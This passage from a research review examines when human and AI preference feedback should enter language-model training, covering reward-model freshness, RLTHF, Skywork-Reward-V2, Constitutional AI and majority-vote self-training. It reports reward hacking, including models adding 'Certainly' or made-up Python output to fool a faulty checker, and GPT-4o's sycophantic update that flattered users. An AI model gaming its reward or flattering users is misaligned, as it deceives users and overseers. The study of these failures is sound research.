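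The first two rows are good evidence that freshness matters. Both use the same number of labels, the same judge and the same starting model, but the newer comparisons cover answers from a model that reinforcement learning has already changed. The third row suggests that older labels remain useful, since replacing some of the newest comparisons with older ones did no harm. The large advantage of using all four rounds comes at least partly from having four times as many labels.

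Wolf and colleagues didn't train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. That test would show directly whether a developer with a fixed number of labels should collect them all at once or in rounds.

Later rounds helped less than earlier ones. The reward model's score and the true score moved closer together, and the true score at a given distance from the starting model rose, but for most methods these gains shrank after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method the researchers tried. The number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger systems, because the language model had only 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

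Keeping the old reward models worked less well than keeping the old labels. Averaging the scores of the smaller reward models across rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest one alone. With larger reward models, averaging did nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons by the fourth round.

The choice of starting model also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's model, fresh labels often failed to undo earlier overoptimization. These models overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Models that restarted from SFT improved every round, even though they mixed old and new comparisons in the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, the loss of varied answers described earlier. They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting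 and final models. These models improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

New labels can therefore correct a reward model without correcting the language model that has already trained on its mistakes. If a developer saves human feedback for the end and finds that the language model has learned to exploit an earlier reward, they may also need to go back to an older checkpoint.

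### Why DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end

The Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach with R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a second stage of reinforcement learning that used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. For helpfulness, these rewards came from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, so this was AI feedback.

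DeepSeek's stated reason was that more steps with this kind of reward could lead to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

Rewards from fixed rules don't become outdated in the same way. A program that checks the answer to a maths problem works equally well on new and old solutions. DeepSeek trained a related model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps using only rules like this. It avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they are vulnerable to reward hacking, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. For helpfulness, where no simple rule was available, DeepSeek limited how long R1 trained against the reward model.

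This reason explains why the preference stage was short but not why it came last, since the model could have trained against the same reward for 400 steps at the beginning. Putting it last may have kept later reasoning training from weakening what the model learned about helpfulness, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't compare the two positions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) offers another explanation, that preference rewards were feasible only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid, but DeepSeek doesn't give this as a reason.

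### Fresh feedback is not the same as late feedback

Suppose a developer can afford 4,000 human comparisons and plans four equal periods of training. The labels could arrive in several ways:

| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly early | 2,500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Even | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mostly late | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
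| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

The Pong experiment and Wolf and colleagues' comparison of first-round and newest labels both support the claim that feedback must be refreshed, which counts against the first schedule. The separate claim that feedback must come late predicts that "mostly late" will beat "mostly early". *B-Pref* found no sign of this in simulated robots, and none of these studies tested it on a language model. None of them tested the last schedule either. It lets people see a nearly finished model, but most of the training happens without human guidance, and a single late batch would also go stale if training continued for long afterwards.

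If a developer trains on human feedback first and AI feedback second, and the AI stage changes the model's answers a lot, people will have judged few answers like the ones the finished model gives. An AI judge can cheaply label new answers throughout training, so the labels cover the model's current answers, but this helps only where the judge doesn't share the model's errors.

A small sample can show whether a reward model trained on human feedback is out of date. People could compare 200 pairs of answers from the current model, and the developer could measure how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. At the $1.30 per comparison mentioned earlier, this would cost $260 and give the agreement rate to within about seven percentage points. If the rate were clearly lower than on the original answers, the reward model would need new labels, no matter how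 many it was trained on at the start.

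## Should human labels come before or after AI labels?

Human labels can come first, to teach an AI judge what people want, or last, to correct the judge's mistakes. Developers have built strong models both ways, but none of them trained on the same labels in both orders, so their results can't show which order is better.

The order of labelling is also different from the order of training. Suppose people label 1,000 comparisons, and an AI judge then labels 100,000 more using the human ones as examples. The developer can still train on the human labels first, the AI labels first, or a shuffled mixture. Only this choice can produce an order effect, because the labels stay the same. The order of labelling matters instead because it changes the labels themselves or which pairs people see.

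### Human labels first, then AI labels about something else

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. People supplied comparisons about helpfulness and a list of around ten principles. The training had four steps:

1. Anthropic used the human comparisons to train a helpful model, which would often comply with harmful requests.
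2. This model answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. It then wrote a critique of each answer based on a randomly chosen principle, and a revised answer, repeating this several times. SFT trained a pretrained model to imitate the final revisions.
3. The new model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI judge chose the answer in each pair that better followed a principle.
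4. Anthropic trained a reward model on these AI labels mixed with the human labels about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

In one example of the second step, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The critique is that getting in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it.

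Anthropic addressed the sampling problem described earlier by training first on revised answers. This made acceptable answers common enough to earn rewards during reinforcement learning, and it shortened that stage.

The method used human labels both at the start, to train the helpful model, and at the end, in the final reward model. SFT started again from a pretrained model, so the first human stage could influence the final assistant only through the text that the helpful model wrote. The method therefore doesn't test whether early human feedback survives later AI feedback in the same network.

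Crowdworkers compared the resulting models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, with models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The models trained with AI labels were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Some of this advantage could come from a change in what Anthropic asked for, and not from the source or order of the labels. In Anthropic's earlier data, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, but Anthropic told those who judged the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

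### Human labels as examples for an AI judge

In Constitutional AI, people and the AI judge labelled different qualities. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people and AI both labelled which of two answers was better overall, and the human labels guided the AI ones. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking the labels. People fully verified fewer than 500,000, and possibly far fewer, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000.

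The first phase started from 80,000 comparisons and ran for eight rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model mainly on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. Wherever it did badly, they searched the unverified data for similar pairs. The number they retrieved for each human-verified pair was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

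where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model gets a pair wrong, the search returns eight similar pairs. At $p = 0.6$ it returns four, and at $p = 0.95$ only one. Several AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, and the researchers combined their votes.

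The second phase needed no new human labels. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model only on the human-verified pairs and used it to filter tens of millions of other pairs. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first phase.

Liu and colleagues repeated the first phase on the same comparisons without human guidance to measure the value of that guidance. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score.

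| Round | Original public labels | AI checking without human guidance | AI checking with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 |

By the eighth round, human guidance had added 4.8 points. When the researchers also added the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed, the gain grew to 8.5 points (83.0 against 74.5). In an early version of the project, adding 12 million comparisons without checking them didn't improve on the starting model.

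This is good evidence that human labels can make later AI labels better, but it doesn't show that the human labels had to come first, because the control removed them instead of moving them later. A test of labelling order would have the AI judges work unguided first, then use the same number of human labels to correct the judges. The eight rounds also alternated between human and AI labels, so human labels came first only at the start of the project.

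The human labels were also partly AI-assisted, since annotators could use search engines and leading language models as long as they made the final decision themselves. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had AI-written notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points with the full set of tools and instructions. An early human stage may therefore help little if the annotators have to work quickly and unaided.

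The final reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four tests after reinforcement learning with the new reward model, compared with 34.4 after reinforcement learning with an older Skywork reward model. The main reward models were trained on the 26 million comparisons as one pool, so these results don't show whether training order matters.

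### AI labels first, then human corrections

An AI judge can label a whole dataset before any person looks at it, and its labels can then help decide what people should check. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two public datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer in every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. For each pair, they then calculated

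$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $y_{\text{chosen}}$ is the answer GPT-4o preferred. A large positive $\Delta$ means that the pair fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A negative $\Delta$ means that it doesn't, because the reward model prefers the answer that GPT-4o rejected.

Sorting the pairs from highest to lowest $\Delta$ gives a falling curve with two sharp bends. GPT-4o's labels are mostly right before the upper bend, called the "elbow", and often wrong after the lower bend, called the "knee". At the "reflection point", $\Delta$ equals the negative of its value at the elbow. Beyond this point, the reward model's scores contradict the label at least as strongly as they support it at the elbow.

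Suppose the elbow is at $\Delta = 2$ and the knee at $\Delta = 0.5$, so the reflection point is at $\Delta = -2$. The rule is then roughly as follows.

| $\Delta$ | GPT-4o's label is | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Mostly right | Keep it |
| 0.5 to 2 | Right a little more than half the time | Keep some, leaving out those nearest the knee |
| −2 to 0.5 | Often wrong | Ask people, starting near −2 |
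| Below −2 | Very likely wrong | Reverse it automatically |

A new reward model trains on the surviving AI labels and the human corrections, normally with four copies of each correction so that the AI labels don't overwhelm them. The researchers then draw a new curve and repeat the process. They work on a random quarter of each dataset, and in each round people label 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole. At the end, the latest reward model labels the full dataset.

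With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs), the reward model's accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR (about 6,500 pairs), it was 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. Xu and colleagues then used the finished labels to train a small language model with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before DPO.

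| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each figure comes from about 4,000 test prompts and has a margin of error of around 1.5 points, so RLTHF's lead over full human labelling is modest. Labelling with AI first helped because GPT-4o's labels made it easier to find the pairs where a human label would change the most. The comparison with randomly placed labels shows this, since both versions used the same number of human labels.

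A further test started from GPT-4o mini's weaker labels and ran for five rounds. It shows how easily a few human corrections can get lost.

| Version | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without extra copies or removal of doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

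The human labels had almost no effect until the researchers repeated them and removed some of the AI labels that might contradict them. In this design, late human correction worked because of its weight in the training mixture, not its place in a sequence. If there is a recency effect, training on the human labels in a separate last stage might also give them more weight, but the study didn't try this.

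The headline result probably understates how much human effort the method needs. The researchers used human labels already in the datasets, but first reversed those that conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on all of them. They reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and treated the result as the truth. This may well have corrected real mistakes, since DPO worked better with the cleaned labels. But it also removed human judgements that are hard for a reward model to predict, and the resulting labels are cleaner than a developer would get from new annotators.

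The selection rule can also miss errors that the AI judge makes consistently. Suppose the judge prefers confident answers, even wrong ones. The reward model learns this preference, so a pair in which the judge chose a confident, wrong answer looks typical and stays near the top of the curve, where people rarely look. If the judge chose the honest, hedged answer in a similar pair, that pair might fall below the reflection point, and the rule would reverse a correct label. In RLTHF, people do check some pairs from the top of the curve, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs, which is enough to reveal a broad disagreement with the AI judge but not a rare one.

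### A reward model that trains on human labels last

RLTHF mixes human and AI labels in every round, so neither has its own training stage. The Chinese company 01.AI trained the reward model for its language model Yi-Lightning in two stages, with human labels last. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the first stage used public preference datasets, including the AI-labelled UltraFeedback. 01.AI trained a trial reward model on each dataset and kept only the datasets that gave good results on the company's own tests.

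The second stage used new human annotations of answers that Yi-Lightning generated at several points during SFT. The criteria depended on the task. For code, for example, they were instruction following, correctness and style. 01.AI paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and left out pairs with similar scores.

If there is a recency effect, this order gives the human labels the most influence. But 01.AI doesn't report the size of either dataset, or results for a version without the human stage or one with the stages reversed. Yi-Lightning ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena when it first appeared in October 2024. Its architecture, pretraining and SFT could all have contributed to that ranking, so it doesn't show that the order worked.

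Although the reward model's training ended with human feedback, the language model's training ended with feedback from the reward model. The reward model selected the best and worst of several answers to each prompt for DPO, then did the same with 16 new answers per prompt in two more rounds.

### The experiment that would compare the two orders

None of these four projects ran its own method in reverse. The missing comparison is different for each.

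| Method | Does one network train on each source in turn? | Comparison that would test order |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | No, it restarts from a pretrained model and later mixes the labels | Separate helpfulness and harmlessness stages, in both orders |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | No, the final models train on one pool | The same number of human labels used to guide the AI judges or to correct them |
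| RLTHF | No, each new reward model trains on a mixture | The finished human and AI labels in separate stages, in both orders |
| Yi-Lightning's reward model | Yes, though the first stage isn't purely AI-labelled | The human annotations first and the public data second |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 comparison is about the order of labelling, while the other three are about the order of training. A method could benefit from one order of labelling and the opposite order of training. For example, researchers could use AI labels to choose which pairs people check, then train the reward model on the human labels first.

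In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) proposed an experiment close to the missing one but left it to future work. A language model would first train on AI feedback as a "warm-up", and people would then compare the resulting model's answers. They instead tested pooling human and AI labels, on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They trained one reward model on both kinds of labels and another on human labels alone, then used each for reinforcement learning.

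| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels against SFT | 71% | 61% |
| Human labels against SFT | 74% | 67% |
| Pooled labels against human labels | 48% | 46% |

Adding AI labels brought no improvement. The difference between 71% and 74% wasn't statistically significant, and human raters liked the two models about equally when they compared them directly. This agrees with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that pooling generally did worse than using the better source alone. The model may have learned much the same thing from both sources, leaving little for the AI labels to add. In the main experiment, AI labels alone gave a win rate of 71% over SFT, and human labels alone gave 73%. Because the labels were pooled, the result doesn't show whether a separate AI stage would help before or after a human one.

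Lee and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Their reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet people liked the two resulting language models equally. They also compared two reward models trained on labels from different AI prompts. In 59% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from the language model trained with the less accurate one (74.2% against 77.9%). A test of feedback order should therefore train a language model with each reward model and compare the answers, rather than rely on reward-model accuracy alone.

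A first test could use HH-RLHF, which already has a human label for every pair. An AI judge could label the same pairs cheaply. A researcher could randomly split the pairs in half, use human labels for one half and AI labels for the other, then run the swap described earlier. The random split would avoid a problem with RLTHF, whose human labels cover unusually difficult pairs. The test wouldn't measure the benefit of having people judge fresh answers, which is the main attraction of the warm-up proposal.

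### When the second stage only repairs the first

If human feedback greatly improves a model that first trained on AI feedback, the reason may just be that the AI stage was poor. This is an example of the judge-quality problem described earlier. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found a problem of this kind in a common way of training with AI feedback.

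At the time, many open models trained first on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then on comparisons judged by the stronger GPT-4. The second stage appeared to help a lot, raising a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points in some of the researchers' experiments. But the two stages differed in both the training method and the quality of the AI model that supplied the data.

To separate these explanations, the researchers had GPT-4 write the answers too. They compared three kinds of training on the same prompts:

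- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the other 90%
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the other 90%

SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat the two-stage training that began with GPT-3.5, for every pretrained model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both stages, training on its comparisons added little or nothing to SFT alone. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. This is striking because GPT-4 also graded the finished models, using the same prompt as in training, which should have favoured the models trained directly on its preferences.

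A small simulation with 100 possible answers suggests why. A strong teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher takes the student most of the way to the 80th percentile. Comparing pairs of the student's own answers helps less, because very few of them are good. In the real experiments, one answer in each pair came from the teacher, so the simulation probably isn't the full explanation. The choice of pretrained model also mattered. Mistral 7B did nearly as well on comparisons built from Llama 7B's answers as on those built from its own (68.5% against 71.1%), while Llama 7B gained little from using Mistral's answers instead of its own (47.6% against 45.0%).

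The experiments used AI feedback in both stages and always ran SFT first, so they don't test the order of human and AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying the result to people, who may write hurried answers but still recognize better ones. If so, human comparisons could add something that human demonstrations lack. Given this result, a test of order could repeat the swap with a stronger first stage to see whether the second stage still helps.

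The weakness they identified is now easier to avoid. Lambert describes models of the GPT-3.5 generation as too unreliable to write or supervise training data, and later ones as far better than people at writing answers. The datasets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3. Recent models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also use new forms of distillation, including on-policy distillation, which makes demonstrations and feedback harder to distinguish.

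Improving the first stage can also make the next one more effective. In Acikgoz and colleagues' experiments, distillation worked better after a short SFT stage.

### Can late human feedback make a model worse?

People who label after an AI judge may not catch its mistakes, even though the usual argument for putting them last is that they will. An update to ChatGPT shows this. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

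OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made its model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so human feedback collected after release probably made the problem worse.

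This can happen even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60. The switch happens when ratings make up about 36% of the total.

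The episode doesn't test training order. OpenAI combines its reward signals during reinforcement learning, so the ratings probably didn't form a separate last stage, and the update changed several other things, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. But the episode is evidence against the idea that late human feedback always improves a model, because the ratings came from real users of an already trained model and still seem to have made it worse.

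Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the model based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

So late human feedback supported conflicting conclusions, depending on who gave it and what they were judging. A user rating one reply can say whether it was pleasant to read, but may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the same update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour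 block a release even when users' ratings are good.

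## When does AI feedback amplify early errors, and when does it correct them?

AI feedback tends to correct random errors and amplify systematic ones, especially when the AI judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is training. Most of the evidence comes from models that train on their own answers to maths problems. These experiments test how labels go wrong, and none of them swaps the order of human and AI feedback. They are still relevant to order because the first stage of training affects which mistakes the model makes at the start of the next.

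### Random, systematic and shared errors

A label error is random if it comes down to chance, such as a slip of the mouse, and systematic if something about the question or the answers makes it likely. Collecting more labels for the same comparison helps only if most people get it right. Suppose people compare a careful, correct answer with a confident, wrong one. If each person has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong answer by accident, a majority of five people gets it wrong 16% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never does. If each person has a 60% chance because the wrong answer sounds better, a majority of five gets it wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

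In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that if many raters work under the same stressful conditions, their choices may all shift in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the shift. They present no new data. A better-supported example of systematic error in their review is that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's stated views. A reward model trained on such labels learns this tendency and can then apply it to far more answers than people ever saw. Putting human feedback first doesn't prevent this, and any later AI judge trained on the same labels can inherit the bias.

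A judge and a model can also share errors. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and so does its AI judge. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge accepts about 4 of the 20 wrong answers. If they get the same 20 questions wrong, the judge accepts all of them. The judge then agrees with the model on all 100 questions, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are good. A human judge who is no more accurate than the AI judge can still be useful if the human's mistakes are different.

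### How much error can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate a lot of random error. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show that if each right-or-wrong label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping, the average update to the model shrinks but keeps its direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{noisy}}] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

$G$ is the combined update from a batch of questions. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the average $G$ is 40% as strong as it would be with true labels. At 50% the average is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

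Wilson and colleagues then flipped the same share of labels using one rule for every question, which was to flip the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table compares the direction of the expected update with its direction under true labels. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means the update points partly the opposite way.

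| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These figures are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1, and the figure for random errors at 30% is the least reliable. The difference between random errors and the length rule is still very large. Random errors on different questions push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the length rule pushes it towards short answers on every question.

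*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for reinforcement learning. The model improves if the reward accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and gets worse if it accepts them less often. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising the rates of both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers from 5% to 30% lowered the best score on programming tests only from 0.892 to 0.869. But the best score was still 0.781 with both rates at 50%, when the reward contains no information about correctness. Much of the score therefore can't have come from the reward, so the small drop at 30% is weaker evidence that training tolerates these errors than it first appears.

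Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on long sums with a checker designed to make certain mistakes. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models added the word, earned full reward even for wrong sums, and stopped improving. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

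The error rate at the start of training predicted these outcomes poorly. A checker that rarely made mistakes on the initial model's answers could still cause a complete collapse, because training made those rare mistakes common. A developer who audits an AI judge only on answers generated before the AI-feedback stage could miss the same problem.

### A majority vote that helps or harms

A model can even serve as its own judge. In majority-vote training, it answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Here is an illustration, not an experiment. A model answers yes-or-no questions, takes the majority of five independent samples as the truth, and trains until its accuracy equals that majority's. If its chance of being right on every question is $p$, its accuracy after one round is

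$$M(p) = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

where the three terms are the chances that five, four and three of the samples are right.

| Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

The same loop corrects errors in the first row, where accuracy starts above 50%, and amplifies them in the second, where it starts below 50%. If human feedback raised accuracy from 40% to 60% before the loop began, the loop would correct errors instead of amplifying them. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would only make the correction faster, because the loop already corrects errors at 60%.

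Real models are more accurate on some questions than others, and an average can hide this. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 15% of the time on another 40. Its average is also 60%. After one round, it is right 99% of the time on the first group and 3% on the second, so the average has barely moved. But the model has lost most of its occasional correct answers to the harder questions and now gives wrong answers to them more consistently.

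Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The first is that a wrong answer wins by chance in the samples drawn, which quickly becomes less likely as the number of samples grows. The second is that the model's most common answer is wrong, in which case more samples make that answer more likely to win. The model generally can't detect this second problem without outside information, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

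Wang and colleagues' experiments included ordinary majority-vote training on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The results look a lot like the illustration.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | Training collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
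| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The models also differ in size and earlier training, so starting accuracy may not be the only reason. A model that starts below 50% can still improve. On a set of competition problems, the smallest general Qwen model went from 22.0% to 33.6%. If a model's wrong answers are spread across many different numbers, the right answer can win the vote with far less than half of the samples.

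The illustration also leaves out how training on one question changes the model's answers to others. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question, because every question in the batch updates the same weights. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes, the mistaken votes had little in common and largely cancelled. Of 66 hard test problems on which the original model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model hadn't trained on any of these problems.

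A wrong majority on one question does little harm if the model's other mistakes are unrelated to it, but training on true answers still worked better. With 64 samples per problem, the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard maths test rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after majority-vote training, and to 84.5% after training on true answers. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 and 26.2 points respectively. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more often.

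These runs were short, and longer ones often fail. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence first improve performance and then make it collapse. The time before collapse depended mainly on the model, not the details of the method, though training on small datasets avoided the collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one model, which specialized in maths, stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training.

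*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small Qwen model trained on its own majority votes ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. All of its samples then agreed, so its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 and the votes could no longer reveal its mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

### Measuring how a model's reward depends on the model

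Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, offer ways to measure this process. Their first measure, reward noise, is the average distance between the rewards that a model receives and the rewards it should receive:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|r_i - r_i^*\right|$$

$G$ is the number of sampled answers to a question, $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $r_i^*$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second measure, coupling, compares the actual reward with $\tilde r_i$, the reward that the model's own votes would give:

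$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(1 - \big|\tilde r_i - r_i\big|\Big)$$

For example, suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six answers are the same wrong one, three are right, and one is a different wrong answer. A majority vote gives a reward of 1 to the six and 0 to the rest, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.9. The coupling is 1, because the reward comes entirely from the model's own votes. A softer rule could reward each answer by its share of the votes, which gives 0.6 to the common wrong answer, 0.3 to the right one and 0.1 to the other wrong one. The noise falls to 0.58, but the common wrong answer still gets the highest reward.

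A third measure is whether the errors mostly over-reward wrong answers or under-reward right ones. Tan and colleagues varied the three measures separately in a small model learning arithmetic. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused a collapse. At a fixed noise level, over-rewarding wrong answers did more damage than under-rewarding right ones, which agrees with the results from the faulty checker. Strong coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

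Their remedy is to pool the votes of two versions of the model. Each version writes eight answers to a question, and all sixteen count as votes in setting the reward. When the versions are confident and agree, the reward is close to an all-or-nothing majority vote. When they disagree, it is closer to each answer's share of the votes, and fewer of the majority's answers enter the training data. The versions train on different questions, which keeps them from becoming too similar, and the researchers merge them into one model at the end.

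The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model's own judgement of its answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of its own votes | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority of its own votes | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
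| Two versions voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The two-version method beat the best earlier one by 2.2 points and came within 1.4 points of training on true answers. However, both versions started from the same pretrained model, so they probably still share its mistakes. The last column shows that every self-rewarding method left the model less likely to find a correct answer in eight attempts than it was before training, a drop that average accuracy doesn't show. If people compared the model's answers after this training, they would see a correct answer to fewer of the problems.

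### Judges that favour answers like their own

Using a separate model as the judge reduces this coupling but may not remove it. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that AI judges favour their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from models that behave similarly. A judge from another company could therefore still share many of a model's preferences.

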